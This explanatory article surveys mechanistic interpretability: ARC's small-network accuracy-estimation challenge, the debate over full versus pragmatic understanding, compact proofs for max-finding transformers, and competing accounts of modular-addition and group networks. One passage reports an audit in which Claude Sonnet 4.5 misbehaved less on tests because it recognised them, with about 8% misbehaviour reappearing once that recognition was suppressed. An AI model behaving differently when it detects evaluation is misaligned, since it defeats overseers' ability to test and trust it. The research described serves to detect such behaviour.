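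The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variance in these inputs, but only about 95% for some subsets. These figures correspond to typical errors of 9% and 22% of the inputs' standard deviation. The reader had only partly traced the formula back to the weights and didn't know how the network tracks the second maximum's position.

The other reader, Martin Keane, set every number in the list to zero except the two largest, and accuracy rose to 100%. The network's mistakes therefore depend on the eight smaller numbers, which should be irrelevant. He also found that removing almost any neuron lowers accuracy sharply, so the eleven neurons without a clear description contribute to it too.

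According to Keane, the hidden state moves along a spiral with each step, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. Two lists are hard to tell apart when their two largest numbers are in the same places but in opposite order, because their final hidden states are very similar. These states differ by an offset about a quarter the size of the main pattern, which raises the logit for one position and lowers it for the other.

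Hilton asked whether this could become a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy. He thought the argument was getting close, but said correlations would have to be deduced from the weights, not just observed while the network runs.

Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. This set stays fairly stable after a large number arrives, and each step is linear once the active neurons are known, so he could combine all the steps after the second of the two large numbers into one matrix. When the largest number comes first, the matrix's largest eigenvalue has a magnitude between 0.76 and 1.05, so applying the matrix repeatedly would shrink most patterns or roughly preserve them. When the second-largest comes first, the magnitude is between 1.37 and 2.91, so some patterns would grow.

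Each arrangement of the two largest numbers has its own matrix, and there are only 10 × 9 = 90 equally likely arrangements, far fewer than the trillions of regions. But the formula for the final state uses only the two largest numbers, and the network makes no mistakes when given only those. Explaining this case therefore gives an accuracy estimate of 100%, which is about as good as an estimate from 20 random runs.

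Estimating the accuracy from the weights requires working out how the eight smaller numbers disturb the hidden state and how often the disturbance changes the answer. One could treat the smaller numbers as random noise and use the weights to calculate how the disturbances in different neurons are correlated. Updating a full table of correlations for 16 neurons takes about 8,000 multiplications per step, or 7.4 million for ten steps and 90 arrangements. The same amount of computation allows about 2,560 sampled runs, which give a standard error of 0.42 percentage points. To match sampling, the calculation would need to be at least that accurate. But the smaller numbers also switch neurons on and off, so their effect is more complicated than added noise.

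### The open challenge

ARC challenges researchers to find a mechanistic method that estimates M(16,10)'s accuracy as well as random sampling does, judged by mean squared error versus compute. Entrants can average the squared error over noisy versions of the network, as ARC did for M(4,3). A good method should also work on the five other networks with the same architecture, which ARC hasn't analysed.

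The noise makes the features less reliable. In each noisy network, the 69 recurrent weights that were close to zero move away from it, and neurons 2 and 4 hold the running maximum less accurately. A method has to predict how these deviations affect the network's accuracy, so it can't ignore approximation errors.

ARC expects a solution to combine features with the symmetries and case-checking it used for the smaller networks, and it expects an algorithm to produce most of it. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published one. Wu and colleagues have beaten sampling on wide networks with random weights, but M(16,10) is narrow and trained. They conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure, provided it also receives information about how training selected the weights.

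### The dispute over full understanding

ARC released these networks during a debate about whether full understanding is a sensible goal. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress by whether a method works on a concrete task. The same month, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he said was his personal opinion.

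Nanda's team uses an audit of Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main example. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognizing tests. Using a single pair of contrasting prompts, Anthropic researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with recognizing tests. When they subtracted this direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had found a serious problem with the tests while understanding very little of the model.

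However, the direction might also contain something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls this unlikely but important to check.

Questions like this are one reason Gao wants a fuller understanding. When researchers want to know whether a model is scheming, for instance, two explanations can predict the same outward behaviour, and then it helps to see the mechanism. He compares this to using a debugger on a program instead of printing a few values at a time. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and thinks a method is more likely to keep working, or at least give some warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

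ARC argues that researchers should start with small networks. It says that fully understanding a network with a few hundred weights should probably be "pretty easy" before anyone can fully understand a language model with billions. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so a complete explanation of a language model would have to cover how it does them. ARC thinks the ambitious side of the field has put too little effort into fully explaining slightly complex networks, compared with partially explaining enormously complex ones.

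This argument is strong for anyone who wants to explain existing language models completely, but it doesn't show that a language model finds the second-largest number in as complicated a way as M(16,10) does. M(16,10) has only 16 neurons for ten positions, and the handmade network, which has six more, is easier to describe. A large model has many more neurons, so its method could be simpler, though training doesn't guarantee this.

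Gao's team trains language models that are meant to be easier to interpret. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of an ordinary language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels. Gao reports that his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity in its own models with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that neurons picked at random from these models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team selects. M(16,10) has the same problem, since understanding its five clear neurons does little to explain the other eleven.

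Nanda's team believes that networks generally have some readable structure that drives their main behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. The team is willing to work with the readable part and either ignore the messy rules or limit the harm they could do. M(16,10) fits this picture only partly. Its readable part doesn't show how the network finds the position it has to report, and removing almost any neuron does serious damage, so ignoring the messy part would mean ignoring much of how the network does its task.

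The team might reply that M(16,10) is the wrong network to learn from. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that toy models are so artificial that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise, and it asks for a stronger justification before anyone works on them. The second-argmax work partly supports this concern. Checking the regions was enough for M(2,2), but M(4,3) also required symmetries, and neither method was enough for M(16,10). These networks were all of one type and trained on one task, so it is uncertain how much of the findings would apply to a language model.

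A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible, because an AI system contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. The commenter argued that even answering one question with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the system invalidates the answer. ARC avoids the first problem by allowing explanations that no person can read. The second problem already arises in M(16,10), where we can't work out the accuracy from the five understood neurons because we don't know the effect of the other eleven.

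Google DeepMind's team can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would succeed with enough time and investment, and calls it one bet among several. Gao concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible", but thinks the potential benefit is large enough to justify trying. They disagree mainly about where researchers should put their effort, and the failure to fully explain one network of 432 weights doesn't settle that disagreement.

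They also disagree about how to measure progress. Gao says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of an explanation he and his colleagues can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. ARC's comparison with sampling is demanding but gives partial credit, since one estimate can be equivalent to 20 runs and another to 33. Nanda's team would rather judge reverse-engineering by its practical results than by approximation error.

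Matching sampling on M(16,10) would have little direct value, because sampling such a small network takes little computation. A mechanistic method would be more useful for failures too rare to show up in any feasible number of runs. ARC says it is more focused on these applications than on understanding for its own sake, and that even partial success with them could bring practical benefits.

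## Transformers that find the largest number: proofs shorter than checking every input

ARC accepts that an estimate of a network's accuracy may be wrong. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a project ARC funded, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues looked for guarantees instead. They trained small transformers to find the largest number in a list, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy using 102 strategies. One strategy was to run the network on every possible list. The others relied to varying degrees on knowing how the networks work, and gave compact proofs, which take far fewer operations to check. We can compare exhaustive checking with proofs based on understanding by their length and the accuracy they guarantee.

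The researchers call the task Max-of-K, where K is the length of the list. In the main experiments, each list has four whole numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Four was the longest length for which running every case was practical. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random seeds, showing each one less than 2.5% of the lists. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all lists. Another 604 networks handled lists of 5, 10 or 20 numbers.

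### How the networks find the largest number

A transformer represents each number in the list as a vector, here with 32 coordinates. An attention head then gives each number a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of number i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over the whole list).

The head uses these weights to average vectors computed from the numbers, and a final matrix turns the result into 64 logits, one for each possible answer. Each network has one layer with one head, no ReLU neurons, and 8,320 parameters.

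Their computation splits into three parts. The attention circuit determines each number's attention score, which can depend on both that number and the last number in the list. The output circuit determines how attending to a given number changes the logits. The direct path carries the last number's effect on the logits without going through the attention head.

Gross and colleagues studied these parts in one network and then confirmed the pattern in all 151. The attention score rises by about 1.24 each time a number increases by 1, so 40 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 39. The output circuit copies whatever number the head attends to. When the head attends only to 40, the logit for 40 is about 22 higher than the others on average. Copying fails for numbers below about 7, but the largest number is that small in only about one list in 8,000. A number's position hardly matters, and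 the direct path is weak, with entries of about 2.5 in size.

We can use these averages to see which lists are difficult. In the list 10, 40, 39, 12, 40 gets about 77% of the attention and 39 gets nearly all the rest, so the logit for 40 leads by about 12. In the list 39, 40, 39, 39, the three 39s together get 47%, and the lead shrinks to about 1.5, which is small enough for the direct path to reverse.

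### Running every list

Each proof has two parts. One is a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, done on paper, that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The researchers therefore didn't need a new argument for each of the 151 networks. Nor does a proof depend on their account of the network being correct. If the account is wrong, the program still returns a valid bound, but a low one. (The argument assumes exact arithmetic, and the researchers left the effects of computer rounding to future work.)

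The brute-force proof requires no assumptions about the attention or output circuits. The program runs the network on all 16.8 million lists and counts the correct answers, so the bound equals the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues estimate that this takes 2⁴⁷ operations, or about 8 million per list. That seems high, because a direct count of the network's multiplications and additions gives about 70,000 per list, or 2⁴⁰ in total.

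Each number added to the list multiplies the number of cases by 64. For lists of 20, the researchers estimate that a brute-force proof would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3.

Even for lists of four numbers, the brute-force check is too long to count as full understanding in ARC's sense. It checks 16.8 million separate results, while the weights contain about 266,000 bits at 32 bits per weight.

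### The cubic proof

A shorter proof uses the network's division into three parts. The program calculates once how each part handles each number or pair of numbers, stores the results in tables, and combines those results instead of rerunning the network.

The proof also checks far fewer lists, because the worst cases have a simple form. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last number is 20, and the other two are x and y. The network is wrong if a rival answer, such as 49, gets a higher logit than 50. Gross and colleagues prove that replacing y with a second x and replacing x with a second y shift the rival's logit relative to 50's in opposite directions, if at all. So one of the two new lists is at least as bad for the network as the original. If the network is right with two x's and with two y's, it must also be right with one of each.

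So the program only has to consider lists with at most three different values, namely the largest number, the last number and one other. It doesn't check each possible order separately either. Position has little effect, so the researchers can assume the worst case for it without weakening the result much.

The proof leaves about 179,000 cases to check, based on a count of the program's loops. The number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values, so Gross and colleagues call the proof cubic.

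The program then works out how many full lists these cases cover. With 50 as the largest number and 20 as the last, the other three positions can hold one 50 and two smaller numbers. There are three places for the 50 and 50 choices, from 0 to 49, for each smaller number, which makes 3 × 50² = 7,500 lists. If the network passes the check for 47 of the 50 smaller numbers, the proof covers every list that uses only those 47, or 3 × 47² = 6,627 lists. Failing 6% of the checks removes 12% of the lists from the guarantee, although the network may well be right on many of them.

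The cubic proof takes 2²⁵ operations, or about 34 million, and guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average. The brute-force method takes 70,000 operations per list, so with the same total it could check only about 500 lists and guarantee 0.003% accuracy.

For longer lists, the same argument guaranteed 94.1% accuracy with 5 numbers, 91.4% with 10 and 88.4% with 20, taking under two minutes each time. A failed check probably lowers the guarantee more for a longer list, because more positions can contain the number that failed.

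### Proofs that use more of the explanation

To avoid cubic growth, the program can't check combinations of the largest number, the last number and a third number. The sub-cubic proofs leave out the third number by using the fact that the head attends more to larger numbers.

For each case, the researchers choose a gap. If the gap is 5, the program treats all numbers at least 5 below the largest as one group. A number that far down gets only about 1/480 as much attention as the largest, so it shouldn't matter much which one it is. The program computes a worst case in which the group draws as much attention away from the largest number as any member could, and pushes the logits in the wrong direction as strongly as any member could, even if no single number does both. It counts lists that contain a number inside the gap as wrong. A gap of 5 in every case would count 1 − (60/64)⁴, or about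 23%, of all lists as wrong before the program checked anything.

The program also has to treat the direct path separately. It takes the worst effect that any last number could have, instead of combining the path with the output circuit for every pair of last and largest numbers. Doing this carelessly can make the bound much looser. For example, suppose one quantity can be +10 or −10, and a second is always its opposite. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −20.

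Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by first moving the part of one quantity that depends only on the shared setting into the other quantity. They then take a separate worst case only for the small remainders. This raises the accuracy that the sub-cubic proof guarantees from 34.9% to 70.2%.

Other proofs also simplify the attention circuit. Its scores form a 64 × 64 table of 4,096 numbers, but nearly every row has the same pattern of rising scores. One row and one column, 128 numbers in all, can therefore describe the table approximately, which is called a rank-one approximation. The program uses this approximate table and bounds the error.

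| Proof, for lists of four | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Rank-one attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Rank-one attention, error bounded more cheaply | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The rank-one proofs save little or nothing at this size. Their advantage would appear only with many more possible numbers or larger vectors.

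One variant, which approximates the direct path and bounds the error crudely, guarantees an accuracy of 0.00034%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million lists. These are presumably lists that repeat a single number four times.

None of these bounds is a good estimate of the accuracy. The cubic bound is 4.6 percentage points too low, while running the network on one random input gives an estimate with a standard error of 2.8 points, because the network is so accurate. A lower bound guarantees a minimum accuracy, which sampling cannot do. But a proof that the network fails at most 4.7% of the time is of little use for estimating the actual failure rate, which is 0.08%.

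### Length, tightness and understanding

Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers that the program must fill in by calculation. The brute-force proof treats the network as an arbitrary table with 64 logits for each of 64⁴ lists, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof needs a table of 4,096 entries for each of the three parts and two tables of 256 for the effects of position. That makes 12,800 numbers, which the researchers round to 2¹⁴.

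The researchers found that, across their proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained. They conclude that short proofs require understanding. Part of this connection is built into the measure, because a program with fewer numbers to fill in usually has less to calculate. Their observations about particular circuits are more convincing. They couldn't shorten the part of the proof about the output circuit, and they also didn't understand how that circuit copies 64 possible numbers accurately through only 32 coordinates.

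Short proofs can also help us understand a model. When the researchers replaced the direct path's effect for each last number with the average over all last numbers, the bound hardly changed, so its effect barely depends on which number comes last. This finding is modest, and the researchers acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

The researchers also found that a more faithful account of the network gives a tighter bound. The rank-one approximation fits some of the 151 networks better than others. They measured the fit by comparing the strength of the main pattern in the attention table with that of the next strongest. On average, the main pattern was about 620 times as strong. They then compared the bounds that a single type of proof gave for different networks, so differences in proof length couldn't explain the result.

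The bounds were tighter where the fit was better. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, a ratio one standard deviation (130) higher came with a guarantee about 2.6 percentage points higher, and the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation between networks. The trend also appeared for longer lists, where the ratio accounted for between 22% and 42% of the variation.

Across all the proofs, however, more understanding goes with worse bounds, because the proofs that use the most understanding are also the shortest and simplify the network the most. A low bound therefore doesn't show by itself that an explanation is poor. It has to be compared with bounds from proofs of similar length.

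### Why worst-case errors compound

The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was what they call structureless noise, or small effects with no discernible pattern. A made-up network with 100 neurons in each layer illustrates the difficulty. For simplicity, each neuron only multiplies the 100 values from the previous layer by weights of +0.1 or −0.1, with no pattern to the signs, and adds the results.

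Suppose our description of the first layer is off by about 0.01 for each neuron. In the second layer, each neuron's error is a sum of 100 terms of size 0.001. If their signs are unrelated, most of the error cancels and about √100 × 0.001 = 0.01 remains, the same as in the first layer. But if all 100 terms have the same sign, they add up to 0.1. If we have to allow for that in every layer, our bound on the error grows tenfold each time.

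| Further layers | Typical error | Worst case, taken layer by layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 100 |

The last column greatly overestimates the worst-case error, because errors that add up without cancelling in one neuron can't do so in all the others. We could prove this by multiplying the layers' weight matrices together. The combined matrix again has weights of around 0.1 in size, so the actual worst-case error is around 0.08, however many layers there are. But multiplying two such matrices takes a million multiplications, while adding up the sizes of the weights in one of them takes only ten thousand additions. If there were ReLU neurons between the layers, we couldn't simply multiply the matrices.

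The same thing happened with the attention circuit, whose table of scores is a product of several matrices. Approximating the finished table causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated the individual matrices and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too high, and the guaranteed accuracy became trivial. The only way they knew to show that the errors don't compound was to multiply out the matrices, which was the work they were trying to avoid.

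### Assuming a lack of structure

When the paper came out, ARC called it a useful springboard but concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. It argued that a lack of structure is generally hard to prove. For instance, nearly everyone expects a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, because there seems to be no reason for any digit to be more common than another, but nobody has proved it. Similarly, the errors in a network may cancel because nothing makes them line up, and then there may be no short proof that they cancel.

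ARC's alternative, which it calls a heuristic explanation, follows its usual rule of assuming no structure until someone points it out. In the made-up network, we would estimate the error at 0.01 after any number of layers. If someone then noticed that all the weights were +0.1 and the original errors all had the same sign, we would raise the estimate for four layers to 100.

ARC illustrates such revisions with a sum of twenty digits. With no information, each digit counts as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, for a total of 90. If the first two digits turn out to be 5 and 4, the estimate becomes 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5, which is also 90. Knowing all twenty digits gives the exact answer. A proof checker, by contrast, accepts or rejects a finished argument and provides no estimate from an incomplete one.

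In the made-up network, the estimate was too low by a factor of 10,000 until somebody looked at the signs. ARC hopes to make such mistakes unlikely by searching thoroughly, whereas a valid proof would hold even if the search had missed something. ARC expects to have to build the explanation during training, so that the explanation can account for how training shaped the network, including any backdoor (hidden behaviour that somebody planted deliberately).

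Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation for the Max-of-K network. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds, but its post gives no figures. The cubic bound is off by 4.6 points, so an estimate can easily be closer.

Sampling is harder to beat. The cubic proof takes 34 million operations, enough to run the network on about 500 random inputs and estimate its accuracy with a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points. Even guessing 100% accuracy for every network would give a typical error of only 0.17 points over the 151 networks. An estimate's closeness to the true accuracy would therefore mean little unless it also predicted how the error rate differs between networks.

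Gross and colleagues partly agree with ARC. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why noise fails to compound, and they suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones for typical cases. But they also say that proofs are hard to write because networks are hard to understand. On that view, a loose bound shows where an explanation is incomplete, whereas ARC thinks some of the looseness would remain even with a complete understanding. We can't tell from the Max-of-K results how much of the 4.6-point gap comes from incomplete understanding.

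### Gross's view in 2025

In *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (March 2025), Daniel Filan asked Gross whether the aim was to get proofs or to measure how good explanations are. Gross said the project started with the first aim and moved towards the second because proofs are very hard to get. He still thought the method could eventually work on larger networks, and said he hadn't hit anything "that seems like a fundamental total obstacle".

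He considered randomness the biggest problem and distinguished two kinds. Some noise does nothing useful anywhere in the network, and he was advising projects that tried to remove it by further training. Other noise comes from circuits that do important work elsewhere, so researchers can't just delete it. He suggested replacing the random arrangements behind this second kind with systematic ones. For example, random vectors with many coordinates are nearly always close to perpendicular, which keeps them from interfering with each other, but checking this for 10,000 vectors means comparing about 50 million pairs. If the vectors followed a known rule, researchers could prove it from the rule instead.

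Both remedies change the network. This is acceptable to a developer who is willing to use the changed version, but the remedies wouldn't provide a proof about a network somebody else has already trained, such as M(16,10).

Filan also questioned whether a bound on average accuracy is useful to people who worry about rare disasters. Gross replied that the proofs divide the inputs into cases and bound each one, so it is easy to give dangerous cases more weight or to check whether any failure exists, though he warned that the resulting bounds might be much worse. He also saw a use for proofs in automated interpretability, where an AI system could produce an explanation that only sounds convincing. If the system has to produce a proof, people can grade its understanding by the proof's length and the tightness of the bound.

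At the time, Gross was trying to get most of a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the first one's activity across all its layers as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Training the crosscoder wouldn't add to the proof's length, which doesn't include the work of finding the proof. The proof would list the features for every input, and a program would use only the network's final step to calculate the accuracy those features imply. The program would then have to bound the difference between the crosscoder's description and the real activity, and track that error through the layers. Doing this separately for each input would save no work compared with checking every input directly, so the method also needs a bound on how far the features' combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

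Louis Jaburi discussed the approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk posted in February 2026 as part of a seminar series on AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. By then, Jaburi and Gross had also worked on compact proofs for networks that learn group operations, such as addition on a clock face.

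## Modular addition networks: explanations called complete and then revised

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 is 1 because the count starts again after 12. Networks that learn it are easy to check completely, but researchers have announced, disputed and replaced several explanations of how they work.

In the best-known version, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by the prime 113. There are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs. The network is a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 weights. Running it on every pair takes about 3.5 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

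The resulting table verifies the network but doesn't explain why its answers are right. Training used only 30% of the pairs, yet the network also gets nearly all of the other 9,000 or so right. In surprise accounting, each answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits to specify, so the whole table has a surprise of about 87,000 bits. The training answers account for only about 26,000 of those bits. The rest must follow from something the network does with every pair, which the table doesn't show.

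Comparing an explanation with sampling doesn't help much either. If a network is always right, running it on a single random input gives the correct accuracy estimate of 100%, but so does guessing 100% without running it at all. Researchers therefore needed other tests.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues wrote that they "fully reverse engineer" the network's algorithm. By their account, the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind later gave up the goal of full reverse engineering.

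For example, the numbers 0 to 6 can be placed at equal distances around a circle, so that each step is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. Adding 3 and 5 means turning three steps from 0 and then five more. Eight steps are one full turn plus one step, so the result is 1.

The network has to express this as a score for each possible answer c. The score is

cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/7,

and k is a whole number called the frequency. At k = 1, each number is one step from the next, and at k = 2 it is two steps. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or a multiple of 7, the angle is a whole number of turns, and the cosine has its highest possible value of 1. Any other answer leaves part of a turn and scores less. For 3 + 5, the scores are:

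| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads by 0.38. Adding the second increases the lead to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score highest on one frequency score lower on the other. Adding frequencies matters much more with 113 numbers, where a single frequency gives a lead of only about 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relies on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores above 2.6.

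To get these scores, the network needs two trigonometric identities. It looks up the sine and cosine of wa and wb, then combines them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

For 3 + 5 with k = 1, this is (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62, the cosine of one step. A similar formula gives the sine. The last layer then computes

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

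This step is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can store. The earlier step is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

### The evidence for the rotation account

Nanda and colleagues found regular waves throughout the network. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were strong where the network first represents the numbers, and later parts used five of those. A weighted sum of the cosines predicted for those five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the logits. For 433 of the 512 hidden neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the neuron's variance.

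They then altered the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits seriously hurt the network's performance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. When they replaced the 433 neurons' outputs with the fitted formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy didn't change.

This is strong evidence that the network relies on the five frequencies, but the explanation has two gaps. An exact description of the network would leave the loss unchanged, and this one improves it, so the trained network also does something that the description omits. The formulas for the neurons are also fits to their outputs, and because a ReLU neuron can't multiply, the fits don't explain how a layer of them produces the products in the identity.

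### A second algorithm with the same answers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. They named the rotation method the Clock algorithm and found that some networks use another, which they named Pizza.

A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. Because the midpoint can lie on either side of the centre, the network needs an absolute value. Two ReLU neurons can compute this, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

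The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The Pizza score has an extra factor for this:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

In the example with seven numbers, 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all give 1. With k = 1, the extra factors for these sums are 1, 0.62 and 0.22, so the right answer's lead is 0.38, 0.23 and 0.08 respectively. A Clock network would give the right answer the same lead in all three cases.

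Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. In one network whose attention weights they had fixed, they isolated one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. Since even the wrong formula fit fairly well, a good fit can prove little unless it is compared with an alternative. The researchers also gradually let the attention weights vary with the input again, and found a sharp change from Pizza to Clock.

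Both kinds of network can answer all 59² = 3,481 pairs correctly, so checking answers could not have revealed the second algorithm. Finding circles in the weights could not have revealed it either, because both algorithms use them. Zhong and colleagues also found many networks that use neither algorithm, which they left for later study. By a strict measure, only about 34% of their one-layer networks had circular arrangements, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers.

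### Opening the black box

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that both accounts had treated the layer of ReLU neurons as a black box. In a Pizza network, this layer receives a midpoint at the angle w(a + b)/2 and has to double that angle. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling by running the layer on every pair of inputs, but they had not explained why it happens.

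Yip and colleagues found the reason in how the neurons are arranged. Nearly every neuron works mainly with one frequency and has its own angle φ. Apart from the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is the same for all neurons, it outputs

ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)),

and adds this to the score of each answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). The output angle is almost exactly twice the input angle.

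A single neuron gives a poor result. But the neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π.

ReLU cuts off the lower half of a cosine wave. The remaining bumps are a mixture of waves, one of which oscillates twice as fast as the original. Multiplying by cos(wc + 2φ) and integrating cancels every wave except that one. Each neuron acts like one of the rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve.

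Using this account, Yip and colleagues could bound the layer's error from its weights, without running it on every pair. For the four frequencies in their main network, they proved upper bounds of 48% to 70% on the average relative error. The actual errors were 3% to 5%, so the bounds were 11 to 16 times too high. Still, a bound below 100% shows that the account describes some of the layer's real behaviour. The proof assumes that the errors of neighbouring rectangles add up, although they partly cancel. The researchers knew this but had no efficient way to calculate the cancellation.

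They also found a problem with the label "Pizza". The network's attention was fixed and its main mechanism was Pizza, but over the whole network the Pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in the logits, while the Clock formula explained 98%. Each neuron carries a weaker wave at twice its main frequency, which raises the right answer's score when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, where Pizza is weak. Zhong and colleagues had noticed such extra circles in their own network but thought they had little effect on its predictions.

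Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, each neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights, as the account requires. In another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons were exceptions.

### Two complete accounts of the same networks

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations that can follow one another and can each be undone. Another is S₅, the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120² = 14,400 pairs, so checking all of them is again easy.

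Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that works for every group. A matrix can represent each operation in a group, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two operations. The network would look up the matrices for a and b, multiply them, then multiply by the matrix that undoes c. If c is the right answer, the result is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The score for c is the sum of the result's diagonal entries, which is highest for the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

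Their evidence resembled that of Nanda and colleagues. Two kinds of matrix explained about 85% of the variance in the logits, and the researchers could recover the product matrices from the hidden neurons. Removing the more important product raised the loss from almost zero to well above that of random guessing.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion, though they also described the networks as completely reverse engineered. They thought that each neuron tests a simple fact about the combined rearrangement, such as whether it moves an object from position 1 to position 5. For that to happen, if one rearrangement moves the object from 1 to some position m, the other must move whatever is at m to 5. One half of the neuron's input assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible positions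 m, and the other half assigns the opposite values. If the positions match, the sum is zero and the neuron is silent, so whenever it fires, the combined rearrangement doesn't move the object from 1 to 5. Enough facts of this kind identify the answer. The sets of rearrangements that share such a fact are called cosets.

Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are the single numbers +1 and −1. They argued that counting shared cosets would produce the same correlations in the logits. The coset account also predicts the results of their own tests, which were more specific than removing components. Reversing the sign of one half of the neurons' input reduced accuracy to 0%, reversing both halves left it at 100%, and replacing ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss.

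### Testing explanations by the guarantees they give

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly. The neurons' values come from a set of points. Each matrix only rearranges these points, just as rotating or reflecting a tetrahedron onto itself rearranges its four corners. For S₅, the usual set is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The paper proves that a neuron's input weights have this structure exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions.

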